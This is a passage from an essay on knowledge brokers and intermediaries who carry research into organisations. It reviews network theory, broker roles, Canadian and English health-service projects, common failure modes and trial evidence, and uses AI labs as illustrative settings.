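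Those eleven gatekeepers had averaged about 74 work conversations a week inside the company and about 5 outside it. Other supervisors who went into management had talked to colleagues nearly as often, about 71 times a week, but to outsiders only 1.5 times. So gatekeepers stood out for their outside contacts, but most of their conversations were still with colleagues. All of them had worked in their project group for at least two years. Allen found something similar in contact between countries. The engineers who connected a laboratory to foreign work were mostly people who had worked abroad and come home, while foreign visitors knew plenty of people abroad but too few in the laboratory. A researcher who spends three months at a frontier lab may also know too few people there.

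The MIT slides say flatly that management cannot create gatekeepers, but Katz and Tushman are less strict. They doubt that a company can order someone to take an interest in outside work, and warn that making the role formal may put off the colleagues it should serve, who need to feel safe bringing their mistakes and naive questions. But a company can find out who already has outside contacts and seat them near the engineers who need them. It can also check whether each important technology in a project has someone who follows it. If a manager asks colleagues whom they consult about outside work and they all name the same person, giving that person more time for it may be better than hiring someone new.

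### Holes in the network

Researchers who study gatekeepers start with a project and look for the people who bring news into it. Ronald Burt, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, started with the gaps between groups. A structural hole is a gap between people who have little or no contact. Burt (2015) describes brokerage as coordinating across the hole and brokers as the people who build the bridges.

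Opinions and behaviour vary less within a group than between groups, so a person with contacts in several groups meets more ways of thinking and can choose among or combine them. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, tested this idea on the managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. Managers whose contacts bridged structural holes, the gaps between groups, had a disproportionate share of the high pay, good evaluations, promotions and good ideas. Able managers may both win promotion and make wide contacts, so the network may not be the cause.

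The theory can help a lab decide whether a post is worth creating. Contacts who know one another tend to supply the same information. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, a critique of Burt's proposed measure of this, notes that as a person's contacts connect with each other, they become redundant and the person no longer bridges a gap between them. A lab whose training engineers already talk regularly to researchers at one university would gain little from a liaison to that university. The same person might be valuable if they connected the lab to a group that nobody at the lab knew, even a less famous one.

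Burt's evidence is mostly about rewards to the broker, though, and a funder wants the people on both sides to benefit. A broker can be promoted for knowing things that colleagues don't, while the research stays unused. In their review *Network Brokerage*, Kwon and colleagues (2020) note that brokers may pursue their own goals or the group's.

A broker's behaviour matters as much as their position. In *Brokerage as a process*, Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014) distinguish the pattern of contacts from what the broker does, and describe three orientations. A conduit passes information along. A *tertius gaudens* ("the third who rejoices") benefits from the separation of the other two parties. A *tertius iungens* ("the third who joins") brings them together. An organisation that wants a method adopted will usually want a *tertius iungens*, since the people adapting the method will need to question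 its inventors directly. In *Structural holes capstone, cautions, and enthusiasms*, Burt (2021) describes a shift in research from brokers' positions to their behaviour, and asks for more replication and more attention to negative results.

### Three models and ten activities

Most of the health literature sorts brokers by the work they do. A knowledge manager finds, appraises and packages research. A linkage agent builds relationships between the producers and users of research. A capacity builder teaches users to find and apply research themselves. In *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers*, Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues (2015) examined how well these models describe real brokers. They screened 6,936 abstracts, kept 29 articles on 22 cases in which someone had worked as a broker in a health setting, and drew ten brokering activities from them.

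The last column of the table is the author's own matching of their activities to the causes of non-use.

| Activity | What brokers did | Cause it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, engage and connect stakeholders | Found people working on the same problem, visited them, clarified their needs | Unknown, not trusted |
| Facilitate collaboration | Ran workshops and journal clubs, cleared up misunderstandings, negotiated shared aims | Not trusted |
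| Identify and obtain information | Turned a manager's question into a research question, searched, appraised the results | Unknown, not trusted |
| Develop analytic and interpretive skills | Taught critical appraisal, mentored staff, helped them interpret studies | Not usable |
| Create tailored knowledge products | Wrote summaries, policy briefs and clinical flowcharts for local use | Not usable |
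| Coordinate projects | Kept contact lists, organised meetings, drafted funding bids | None directly |
| Support communication and information sharing | Sent updates, briefed decision-makers, presented findings | Unknown |
| Develop and maintain networks | Recruited members, set up reporting, publicised the network | Unknown, not trusted |
| Facilitate and evaluate change | Assessed readiness, led the introduction of guidelines, tracked results | Not usable, partly unwanted |
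| Support sustainability | Pressed for staff time, asked managers to include use of evidence in appraisals | Partly unwanted |

None of the ten activities gives anyone access that their organisation has refused. The closest any brokers came to changing incentives was encouraging senior staff to include evidence-informed decision-making in performance appraisals, which could change what employees have reason to do if the managers agree. A broker has little chance of achieving this unless a senior manager listens to them.

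The list also shows why "knowledge broker" is a poor job description by itself. A person could spend a year on meetings, contact lists and newsletters and do three of the ten activities well, without addressing the reason nobody uses the research. A manager should start from that reason. If staff do not know which studies to believe, they need a knowledge manager skilled in appraising research. If they and the researchers misunderstand each other, they need a linkage agent. If they get good summaries but cannot apply them to their own cases, they need a capacity builder. The last two roles often go together, because staff may only accept teaching from someone they know.

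The evidence that real brokers fall into the three models is weaker than it may look. Bornbaum and colleagues took the models from earlier writers and sorted their findings under those headings, which makes agreement likely. They found that activities often overlapped several models and that brokers worked as a mixture of all three. They did not claim that their list of activities was complete, since brokers adjust their work as new needs appear. Their review was also inconclusive on whether any of these activities work.

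### Five positions between two groups

The three models don't specify which group the broker should belong to. Gould and Fernandez (1989) provided a vocabulary for describing this, as part of a network analysis method that researchers still use widely. In their method, person *b* is the broker on a path from *a* to *b* to *c* if *a* passes something to *b*, *b* passes something to *c*, and *a* has no direct tie to *c*. Once an analyst has divided everyone into groups, such a path can take five forms. The capital letters in the table stand for groups, and A is always the broker's own.

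| Role | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A → A → A | A lab engineer carries a result from one colleague to another |
| Consultant | B → A → B | An outside assessor takes a warning from a lab's safety team to its release managers |
| Gatekeeper | B → A → A | A lab employee brings a university's finding to colleagues |
| Representative | A → A → B | A university researcher takes a colleague's finding to a lab |
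| Liaison | B → A → C | A government institute passes a university's finding to a lab |

Two of these words have other meanings. Allen's gatekeeper is a person with unusually many contacts inside and outside their organisation, but here someone can be a gatekeeper on a single path. In everyday speech a liaison is anyone whose job is to keep two organisations in touch, but Gould and Fernandez use the word only for someone who belongs to neither. *Information seeking for making evidence-informed decisions* applied Gould and Fernandez's scheme to the staff of a Canadian public health department.

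Suppose three outside safety researchers each inform a person, L, who informs two members of a frontier lab's safety staff. None of the researchers has direct contact with either staff member, so L is the broker on 3 × 2 = 6 paths from a researcher to a staff member.

L is on six paths whoever employs L, but L's role on all six depends on the employer. If L works for the lab, every path starts outside and ends with L's own colleagues, so L is a gatekeeper. If L works for the outside group, L is a representative. If L works for a third body, such as a government institute, L is a liaison.

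That result also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If the three researchers work at three different universities, and L works at one of them, L is a representative for the colleague at that university (two paths) and a liaison for the other two (four paths). An analyst who treats all academics as a single group would miss this difference, which could matter if researchers at the other two universities suspect that L promotes the work of L's own department.

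Now suppose one researcher meets a staff member at a conference and begins sending them results directly. That pair no longer needs L, so L's count falls to five. In general, L's count is the number of researchers times the number of staff, minus the number of direct ties between them. If all six pairs were in direct contact, L's count would be zero.

L may well have introduced those two people. If so, the count fell because L did the job well, and a funder who judged L by the number of brokered paths would be rewarding the *tertius gaudens*, the broker who keeps people apart. A falling count could also mean that contact has stopped, for instance because L has fallen out with a researcher, so the funder would have to ask which had happened.

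The example so far also covers only information going into the lab. If the two staff members also tell L what happened when they tried a method, and L tells the researchers, the network gains another six paths. If L works for the lab, L is a gatekeeper when bringing information in and a representative when passing it out. The outward paths are probably harder for L to use, because an employee may not be free to repeat what colleagues say.

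### Trust, authority and the choice of employer

A tie in such a network shows that information passes between two people, but not how good the information is or whether the recipient believes it. One researcher may send L a freely available published paper, and another may send an unpublished result that shows the lab's main test to be faulty, yet each tie adds two paths. Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011), in *Stabilizing brokerage*, call brokerage a fragile relationship, and a network map made in one month may not hold in the next.

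The count also doesn't measure authority. L could hold either of two jobs at the lab and be on six paths in both. As a junior researcher whose colleagues read the papers L forwards, L would have to persuade somebody else to change the lab's practice, but as head of the team that decides which tests every new model must pass, L could change it that week.

It can be hard even to establish who talks to whom. At the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied, both parties mentioned 68 per cent of the internal conversations that staff reported. The researchers could not confirm conversations with outsiders, which matter most for studying intermediaries, even though they had the company's cooperation and weekly records from hundreds of staff. Someone mapping contacts with a frontier lab from the outside would have much less information and would probably miss private conversations altogether.

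For these reasons, an organisation deciding whom L should work for should give trust and authority more weight than the number of paths. A lab employee has the best chance of getting an outside test into the training routine and seeing what happens to it, but researchers may hesitate to show unfinished work to a company that could use it without telling them. An L from the outside group will understand the method and may notice when a shortcut spoils it, but depends on the lab for access. A third body makes most sense when several labs and research groups need to share findings and none would accept a competitor's employee as the go-between. It would have to win access from each lab separately, and would have no colleagues inside them to explain why a test had quietly been dropped.

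## Setting up the role, and how it goes wrong

After deciding whom a broker should work for, an organisation still has to settle the broker's hours, how many groups to serve, what skills to look for, how much authority the broker will have and how long the role will last. Publications on brokering seldom cover these decisions in detail. Two projects in Canadian public health departments are exceptions, partly because the brokers kept daily journals.

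Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues (2009), in *A description of a knowledge broker role*, describe a broker who spent a year helping 30 departments use research on healthy body weight in children. The randomised trial she worked in found no overall gain from adding her to cheaper methods. She first assessed what each participant had the authority to decide and what their department offered in databases, training and incentives. She then contacted everyone at least once a month, sent them systematic reviews with short summaries, and used journal alerts to find new studies. She also offered each department a one- or two-day visit to help teams plan programmes and teach staff to judge the quality of a study. She met with anywhere from the participant alone to more than 100 of their colleagues.

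In a later project with three Ontario departments, two brokers gave each department two days a week for about 22 months. Dobbins, Greco and colleagues (2019) report in *A description of a tailored knowledge translation intervention delivered by knowledge brokers* that the brokers mainly guided staff through rapid reviews of the research on a decision the department faced. Both accounts rely heavily on the brokers' own journals, and Paula Robeson, the broker in the obesity trial, co-wrote the first. The accounts are better evidence of what brokers do than of whether their work was effective.

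### Employer and workplace

One organisation can pay a broker who works in another. McMaster University employed both Ontario brokers, but they worked partly in the departments. *Knowledge Brokering* (2019) also mentions consultants and posts paid for by joint funding bodies.

An outside employer makes it easier for a broker to stay neutral. Traynor, DeCorby and Dobbins, in *Knowledge brokering in public health*, interviewed staff from both Canadian projects, who valued the brokers' objectivity. One practitioner admitted she or he was emotionally invested in the answer to a question, and said the broker kept reminding the team that they were looking for the truth. An insider whose manager wants a particular answer may find it harder to give that reminder. But an insider already knows which meetings matter, and may stay with the organisation after the post ends. Joint funding gives both sides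 a reason to care about the post, though it can leave the broker with two managers who want different things.

The broker's workplace may matter as much as the employer. The three Ontario departments chose different arrangements.

| Department | Broker's time on site | Staff mentored | Staff in large-group training | Rapid reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of it, two days a week | 48 | 33 | 18 |
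| B | About a quarter, the rest remote | 12 | 76 | 5 |
| C | About a quarter, the rest remote | 17 | 49 | 5 |

Department A produced more than three times as many reviews as either of the others, but its greater contact with the broker may not be the reason. It served a large population, had committed money and staff, and had a chief medical officer who already wanted decisions to rest on evidence. The schedule changes that the other two departments requested are more informative. Their broker at first came for two days in one week of each month. After six months, one department asked for half a day every week and the other for a day every fortnight. The total time on site hardly changed, so they seem to have wanted shorter gaps between visits. The first department said more frequent visits would help staff working with the broker keep up their momentum.

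### Hours and number of organisations

A full-time broker has time to prepare properly. In the obesity trial, the broker spent 40 to 50 per cent of their time early on, and about 30 per cent later, preparing for contact with participants. Someone who fits brokering around another job will probably cut this preparation first. Research Impact Canada, a network of universities, summarises interviews with brokers at the University of Edinburgh, which suggest that short contracts and posts that mix brokering with other functions leave less time for brokering and produce a transient workforce.

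Part-time brokers stay up to date in their own profession and have a career to return to, and their colleagues still see them as one of their own. *The ‘dark side’ of knowledge brokering* (Kislov, Wilson and Boaden, 2017) recommends supporting brokering within a wider professional or managerial role as one alternative to full-time posts. This can work if the employer protects the hours for brokering, because clinics and product releases have deadlines and conversations with universities can always be postponed.

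Each organisation gets much less of a broker's time when the broker serves many. The trial's full-time broker had 30 departments and a French-speaking colleague on a fifth of a post had six, so each department's share was about eight working days in the year, including preparation. In the Ontario project, each department had two-fifths of a post for 22 months, or about 22 times as much broker time in total. Visiting all 30 departments for a day or two each would have taken the trial's full-time broker 30 to 60 days, not counting travel.

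A broker who serves many organisations costs each one less and can see which problems they share. Robeson noticed that departments across Canada were struggling with much the same questions about children's weight, and came to think that an online network, where they could share literature searches and appraise studies together, would have used her time better. The disadvantage is that people drop out unnoticed, because a broker with 30 clients has little time to find out why someone has gone quiet. About a third of participants had very early contact with Robeson and tended to make more use of her afterwards, while another 30 per cent engaged very little or not at all. The two groups had started with similar skills, but keenness may explain both the early contact and the later engagement.

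Dobbins and colleagues also regretted working with only one decision-maker in each department. They thought several participants would have given the organisation enough skilled people to carry the work on. If a funder can afford one broker, it may be better for that broker to spend the first year with four or five people at each of two or three organisations than with one person at each of 30.

### Skills

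For the obesity trial, the team looked for someone with a master's degree, broad knowledge of Canadian public health, some research experience, and practical experience with weight programmes and with making decisions in a public health department. Few people have all of these, so an employer has to decide which to give up.

Kislov and colleagues describe the trade-offs of each professional background. Clinicians have credibility and know the guidelines and the setting, but may know little about managing a project. Nurses and allied professionals can also struggle to persuade doctors. Managers know how to get things done in an organisation but may be unable to appraise a study, which weakens their credibility with clinicians. Researchers can appraise studies but have an interest in producing more research and may underestimate how complicated practice is.

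Other people can fill some of these gaps. A librarian can do the searching, as library staff did in some of the Ontario departments, and a statistician can check a difficult paper. It is harder for them to make up for a broker's lack of credibility. Staff told Traynor and colleagues that they trusted the brokers for their combination of public health experience and research expertise, and also mentioned their patience, approachability and encouragement. An employer could therefore watch each candidate explain a real study to a sceptical practitioner. A candidate who has the technical skill but can't do this would suit a post that mainly involves finding and summarising research.

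### Access and authority

A broker with authority can change a routine directly, but colleagues may be less open with them about mistakes. A broker without authority has to persuade people who may not reply to emails. Chew, Armstrong and Martin (2022), in *Understanding knowledge brokerage and its transformative potential*, show how badly a post without authority can turn out. They followed seven brokers for four years in an English partnership between a university and local National Health Service (NHS) organisations. The partnership had £20 million over five years, but the brokers had no budget. They were on the same grade as a newly qualified midwife or pharmacist, and most had recently graduated. One manager said the partnership nevertheless expected them to talk to chief executives and change the research culture.

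The Ontario brokers relied on the authority of senior managers. They met regularly with the management teams, and in one department the broker argued for staff to have time to work on evidence. Where managers did not understand how long the work took, staff were short of time and felt pressure to finish quickly. Dobbins and colleagues add that spoken support from leaders was not enough, because staff tended to copy what senior managers did. A director who asks for the evidence behind a proposal in front of the whole team probably helps a broker more than one who praises research in a newsletter.

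To work, the role would need at least a named senior sponsor, a standing invitation to the meetings where users make the relevant decisions, access to records of current practice, and a small budget. An AI lab would also have to specify what the broker may publish and which internal systems they may use. The broker should be able to take a blocked proposal to someone with the power to overrule the objection and get a reasoned answer, but doesn't need that power themselves.

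Everyone involved also needs to know what the broker is for. Some participants in the Canadian projects made good use of their broker only after they understood the role. *A mixed methods examination of knowledge brokers* reports that such roles in Canada tend to be neither formal nor routine, so most new colleagues will never have worked with a broker. A single page that names the research problem, the people the broker will help and three things the broker will not do would probably clear up more confusion than a long job description.

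### Length of the post

A short post is cheaper, and it is long enough for a broker with one finding to convey to one group. It also gives staff a reason to learn the skills quickly. But the obesity trial suggests that a year is too short for a broker who has to build trust and teach. The team had expected to spend two or three months developing participants' skills, and it took six. Some participants first met the broker two or three months after the start, so their teaching would have run to the eighth or ninth month, leaving three or four months to apply it. The researchers concluded afterwards that changing how organisations use evidence probably takes several years.

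That conclusion is hindsight from one project, which didn't compare short posts with long ones. Still, a funder who wants lasting change should probably plan for at least two years and decide on renewal well before the contract ends, because a broker with two months left will be looking for another job and colleagues will have stopped bringing new questions.

### Things and organisations that both sides can use

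Some of the work of connecting two groups does not need a person in the middle. A boundary object is something that different groups use for their own purposes but still recognise as the same thing. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's scientists wanted precise records to study how animals and their environments change, but they depended on amateur collectors and trappers, who had their own reasons for catching animals. Standard forms for recording each find allowed the two groups to cooperate, because scientists who had not been in the field could use records made by trappers who had no interest in evolution.

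The cancer nurses' telephone protocols served a similar purpose. A nurse could use one to handle a call, and a researcher could compare it with the record of the call to see whether the nurse had followed the evidence. A good boundary object reduces how much a broker has to explain, and it remains after the broker's post ends. But two groups can use the same form for years without noticing that they mean different things by one of its headings, so somebody should occasionally ask both sides what an entry means to them.

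David Guston, an American scholar of science policy, described boundary organisations in 2001 as places where people from science and politics work together with professional mediators, with separate lines of accountability to each side. One example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the harm air pollution does. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle makers it regulates share the institute's core costs. In the 1990s industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute commissioned independent researchers to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they reported that the main findings held up. If only one side had funded the institute, the other could have dismissed the result more easily.

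An institution of this kind gives its brokers an employer that neither side controls. It also needs its own staff and governing body, and both sides have to keep funding it even when they dislike a finding. That expense makes sense for a dispute that affects a whole industry, but hardly for one hospital that wants to use research on patient falls.

### How brokering fails

Much of the evidence on failure comes from English health partnerships. Kislov and colleagues wrote an essay rather than a systematic review, drawing partly on their own experience in such a partnership. Chew and colleagues spent about 250 hours observing their seven brokers and did 31 formal interviews. This evidence can show how a role goes wrong but not how often it does. Some of the remedies below come from these researchers, and others are inferences from what they saw. Nobody has tested the remedies against one another.

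**Low status.** The English brokers often learned from circulated minutes, or from their managers, that their work had been discussed at a meeting they had missed. The personnel department could not work out where one broker's post belonged, so that broker ended up with an office in a former asylum that was about to close. Academics dismissed brokers for lacking a doctorate. Martin, Chew and Armstrong (2021) conclude in *Stateless nomads, with little to trade*, a short account of the same study, that brokers need enough of what each side values, such as contacts, expertise and resources, to influence both. Chew and colleagues warn that the way the partnership worked would probably have constrained all but the most powerful people. Its main funder judged it chiefly on publications, doctorates and further grants, so researchers had little reason to spend time with a broker. Hiring someone more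 senior and giving them a budget would probably not have overcome that indifference unless the funder had also changed what it counted.

**Divided loyalty.** A broker has to be close enough to each group to understand it, and each group may then suspect them of working for the other. Some brokers in the studies that Kislov and colleagues cite met hostility and scepticism from other professionals, or felt isolated among them. Likely early signs are that people stop talking frankly when the broker comes in, or that the broker gives the two sides different accounts of the same problem. It helps to agree at the start which confidences the broker will keep, and who will decide if the two sides want incompatible things. Regular contact with brokers elsewhere can reduce the isolation, but it won't settle a conflict between two employers.

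**Capture.** A captured broker serves only the more powerful side. The English partnership had set out to change both research and practice, but university researchers led its work programmes. When a review found too little progress in getting research into use, they treated this as a problem with the NHS, and the brokers' work narrowed to helping NHS staff absorb research. Some brokers eventually settled on the practice side, where colleagues welcomed some of their skills. One noted in a diary that a doctor had appreciated help with a statistical analysis. This helped the doctor, but the university had lost a channel through which the NHS might have changed the university's research. A funder can detect capture by asking for a recent example of each side changing its plans because of the other. If only one side has done so, the broker has probably been captured, and someone from the neglected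 side should help set the broker's objectives and judge the work.

**Overload.** The English brokers' job descriptions were ten pages long, and one broker complained that they listed almost everything yet were uninformative. Another felt that brokers were given any task that didn't fit into research. Overloaded brokers tend to do the tasks that are quickest to finish and easiest to count. Kislov and colleagues observe that finding and circulating evidence can crowd out building relationships and teaching, which take longer and produce less to report.

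Brokers with clinical expertise may also do the work themselves instead of helping colleagues do it. In one English project, specialist nurses working as brokers audited general practices' records of patients with chronic disease, because that was easier than getting the practices' own clinicians to change how they worked. The project met its formal targets, but Kislov and colleagues question how much the clinicians learned and whether the improvement lasted. A manager can check for this problem by asking staff to repeat the task without the broker. The remedy is to limit the broker's duties to those that address the reason the research goes unused, and to have staff do the task while the broker watches.

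**Filtering and hoarding.** Brokers have to filter because users don't have time to read everything. This becomes a problem when nobody else can see what a broker left out. A broker may favour research groups they know, or hold back a finding that would annoy the person who renews their contract. Some may also hoard contacts, like the *tertius gaudens* who gains by keeping people apart. Kislov and colleagues point out that when an organisation leaves brokering to designated individuals, the flow of knowledge depends on those individuals' preferences, connections and skills, which can create bottlenecks even if they have good intentions.

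Users can't easily notice this, because they don't know what they are missing. Their manager can ask them whom they could call on the other side without going through the broker. The manager can also ask an outside expert, once or twice a year, which recent studies should have reached the team, and compare that list with what did. Brokers can make this easier by keeping a short open record of the research they rejected, with reasons. Employers should also credit brokers for introductions that lead to direct contact.

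An organisation can come to depend on its broker, whose knowledge and skills can leave when they do. A broker can therefore be helpful and popular for two years while the organisation learns very little. One warning sign is that staff bring the same kind of question in month 18 as in month 2. In Ontario, the brokers gradually handed tasks over as staff improved, until some staff could work with little supervision. One department decided to train its own staff as internal brokers, which only helps if they have time to broker after the outside broker leaves. Another adopted a policy on using evidence and made a committee responsible for maintaining it. *Building capacity for evidence-informed decision making in Canadian public health* (Dobbins, Traynor and Greco, 2015), a brief report on the project, found that improvements lasted where organisational mechanisms were present. English health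 partnerships have also relied on online courses and on training people who then train others, according to *Models and approaches for building knowledge translation capacity and capability*.

### One person's job or a shared one

Several of these failures arise because so much depends on one person. Kislov and colleagues doubt that many people can search and appraise research, negotiate between groups, teach, and keep the respect of doctors, managers and academics all at once. They also question whether organisations could find and keep enough people who can. They propose replacing individual brokers with teams that include academics, clinicians, managers, information specialists and service users, each credible with a different group. Under their proposal, organisations would treat brokering as core business, offer training and a route to promotion, and bring in people who already do it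 informally. *Tapping into the power of coproduction and knowledge mobilisation* draws on their essay to make a similar case, describing brokering as a collective process within teams.

A team can survive one member's departure, and its members can notice when a colleague filters too much or takes one side. The English partnership's experience is also a reason not to rely on designated brokers, because once it had them, researchers could treat getting evidence into practice as the brokers' job and carry on with their own projects.

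The reply is that when everyone shares a duty, no one may carry it out. The Ontario project gives this worry some support, since staff sometimes saw working with evidence as an addition to an already full workload, and it lost out to other priorities. If a whole team is responsible for following outside research and nobody has time for it, each member can reasonably assume that somebody else is doing it. Kislov and colleagues accept that making brokering everyone's job takes substantial commitment and investment, and expect it to remain confined to specialist organisations unless incentives change.

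The two positions are compatible if several people share the work and one of them is accountable for it. They can all search, appraise, teach and introduce colleagues to outsiders, while the accountable person has protected hours and has to explain each quarter what reached the team and what happened to it. A small organisation could begin with two people, one from each side. If the organisation can't fund protected time for even one person, calling brokering a shared responsibility probably won't make it happen.

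## Whether brokering improves uptake: the trials and reviews

A full-time broker costs as much as any other professional, so a funder needs to know whether the post changes practice more than a cheaper method would. The best test is to randomly assign some organisations a broker and others something simpler, then compare what they do afterwards. Researchers have reported at least four such trials, three in health services and one in local government. None clearly showed that organisations with a broker made more use of research. However, most were too small to detect a modest gain, and one study without a comparison group reported large gains.

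### The Canadian trial

Paula Robeson spent her year as a broker with 30 health departments as part of a trial that the Canadian Institutes of Health Research funded in 2003. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) reports the results. The team invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. They sorted the departments by the size of the population served, then used a computer to assign 36 to each of three groups.

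Every department could use health-evidence.ca, an online registry of systematic reviews, which held the full texts and short summaries of seven good reviews on promoting healthy body weight in children. The registry group got nothing more. The message group also received seven weekly emails, each linking to one of the reviews. The broker group received the emails and had a broker for a year. The trial therefore tested what a broker adds to a registry and targeted emails. This matches the decision funders usually face, which is whether to pay for a broker as well.

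Interviewers telephoned one person in each department before the year began and again just after it ended. The main question was how much a recent decision about children's weight had drawn on research, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Because other researchers had criticised this kind of question, the team also counted how many of eleven evidence-based approaches each department was using, such as setting goals for individuals, involving families, and pressing schools for more physical education classes.

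The table shows the averages that the researchers' statistical model estimated, with the change over the year added to the starting value.

| Group | Departments at start and follow-up | Rating of research use (1 to 7) | Supported approaches in use (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 36, then 29 | 5.43, then 6.17 | 6.50, then 6.22 |
| Registry and messages | 36, then 30 | 5.61, then 5.93 | 5.49, then 6.88 |
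| Registry, messages and broker | 36, then 29 | 5.45, then 6.10 | 6.53, then 6.06 |

Ratings of research use rose in all three groups, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. But the message group gained 1.67 more approaches than the registry group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.37 to 2.97. The broker group gained 0.19 fewer approaches than the registry group, with an interval from 1.50 fewer to 1.12 more.

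Dobbins and colleagues concluded that tailored messages worked better than a broker, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The message group started one approach behind the others, and a group that starts low by chance tends to drift back up. By the end it was only about two-thirds of an approach ahead of the registry group. The broker group received the same messages and gained nothing, so either the broker cancelled out their effect or the apparent effect was partly chance. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker may have diluted the message, or that teaching people to appraise research slowed their decisions. Both are possible, but chance requires fewer assumptions.

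### What the trial could detect

A trial that shows no difference is informative only if it would have picked up a difference worth having. The usual yardstick is the smallest true difference that a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting with a two-sided 5 per cent test. For two groups of *n* departments each, measured in standard deviations (the typical distance of one department's score from the average), it is about:

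2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With 36 departments in each group, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 36), or about 0.66 standard deviations. The square root is the uncertainty in the difference between the two group averages. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80 per cent chance of crossing it. Only 29 or 30 departments in each group answered the second survey, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.73.

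The standard deviation in the count of approaches was about 2.5, so the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect was roughly 1.8 approaches out of eleven. The width of the reported confidence interval implies almost the same figure, 1.9. Methods like these often achieve gains of only 5 or 6 percentage points, or about 0.6 of an approach. If a broker had achieved that, the trial would have had about a one in seven chance of detecting it.

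The trial is evidence against a big effect, but it provides little evidence about smaller gains. The top of the confidence interval is a gain of 1.12 approaches over the registry alone, so a funder should not expect a remote broker with 30 clients to add two or three.

Even if all 141 Canadian departments had joined a two-group trial, the smallest detectable difference would still have been about 0.47 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 174 departments in each group, more than the whole country has. Researchers who want to measure modest effects of brokering on organisations therefore have to work across several countries or find an outcome measured more precisely than one person's recollection over the telephone.

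The telephone survey had other weaknesses. In 30 per cent of departments a different person answered the second time, which may account for some of the apparent change. Weight programmes ran across several divisions, so a single respondent might not know about all of them. The researchers also kept departments that had made little or no use of their broker in the analysis. That is the right choice for a funder, who will also be paying for a broker some people ignore, but the result understates what a broker might do for people who want one.

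### Departments that valued research and departments that didn't

Dobbins and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on a department's research culture, meaning how much respondents thought it valued research in its decisions. For the count of approaches, the model predicted that departments scoring 4 out of 7 on culture would improve most with a broker and somewhat with messages alone. Departments scoring 6 improved a good deal with messages and, if anything, declined with a broker. Dobbins and colleagues had expected departments that valued research less to gain less from any of the methods.

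This result makes sense. A department that already wants research may need only the right review at the right time, and a broker who asks it to revisit its decisions could slow it down. A department with little interest in research has more to learn from a broker who visits, explains and teaches.

But the statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. It appeared in the secondary outcome, and the researchers had examined several organisational characteristics. When they put several of these into the model together, they found no significant differences. A trial also needs roughly four times as many participants to detect a difference in effect between kinds of organisation as to detect an overall effect of the same size. This trial was too small to detect a modest overall effect of brokering, so it was certainly too small to settle where brokering works best. The finding is a good reason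 to run another trial, but it gives little support for sending brokers only to organisations that place little value on research.

### Physiotherapists with a broker down the corridor

Bornbaum and colleagues reviewed the Canadian trial along with everything else they could find up to November 2014. Only eight of the 22 cases in their review had evidence on whether anyone's knowledge, skills or practice had changed. Six of the eight reported some kind of gain. In one, brokers taught staff to write policy briefs, and three of the six organisations later developed policies for a healthier workplace. The reviewers judged the methods in all six cases too weak to show that the brokers were responsible.

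Only two studies met the reviewers' standards, the Canadian trial and a study of physiotherapists. One found no clear effect and the other found a positive one, so the reviewers called the evidence inconclusive.

The most encouraging result in the field comes from a study of physiotherapists. *Using knowledge brokers to facilitate the uptake of pediatric measurement tools* (Russell, Rivard and colleagues, 2010) describes an effort to get physiotherapists at 28 children's rehabilitation organisations in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia to use four tools for measuring and predicting how children with cerebral palsy move. Twenty-five physiotherapists became brokers to their own colleagues and were paid for two hours a week over six months. A research coordinator answered the brokers' questions, and the brokers could compare notes online and in conference calls. The researchers planned the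 work around the action cycle of the Knowledge-to-Action framework.

The researchers asked 122 therapists how well they knew each tool and how much they used it. In the two western provinces, the share who had used the simplest tool rose from 53 to 85 per cent in six months, and the share who had used the newest, a set of growth curves, from 8 per cent to just over half. In Ontario, where therapists had helped to develop the tools, use of the growth curves rose from 39 to 76 per cent. Reported use rose significantly for every tool except an older, longer test that one of the other three had improved on. A year after the payments to the brokers' employers stopped, the gains remained among the 95 therapists still responding.

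Bornbaum and colleagues reported no significant methodological concerns about this study, which seems generous. It had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many therapists would have taken up the tools anyway. Russell and colleagues reply that the tools had been available for years without becoming routine. That is a fair point, although the growth curves were recent and probably still spreading. The therapists also reported their own use, knowing that a colleague was promoting the tools, and self-reports can mislead in either direction. Russell and colleagues cite a trial with mental health practitioners in which a chart audit found a difference in use that did not show up in the practitioners' own answers. Members of the team had developed the tools, and three authors received royalties from the manual for one tool, though two of them put the money into a research account.

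The amount of broker time does not explain the difference from the Canadian trial. Twenty-five brokers working two hours a week for 26 weeks gave about 1,300 hours, or around six working days for each organisation, compared with about eight days for each department in Canada. Two other differences seem more important. The physiotherapists were brokers to people they saw every day, and they promoted four finished tools with ready-made manuals and slides, whereas the Canadian broker taught people in distant offices to find and judge research in general. The studies also differed in method, and a trial with a proper comparison group might have shown considerably smaller gains for the physiotherapists.

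### Later trials

While planning a trial with local councils in Victoria, Australia, a University of Melbourne team found only one earlier controlled study of such methods in public health, the Canadian trial (Armstrong, Waters and colleagues, 2013, *Knowledge translation strategies to improve the use of evidence in public health*). The team's own trial, on preventing obesity, ran from November 2009 to October 2011. Fourteen councils got online summaries of the evidence, and another 14 got the summaries plus monthly contact from a broker and group training twice a year.

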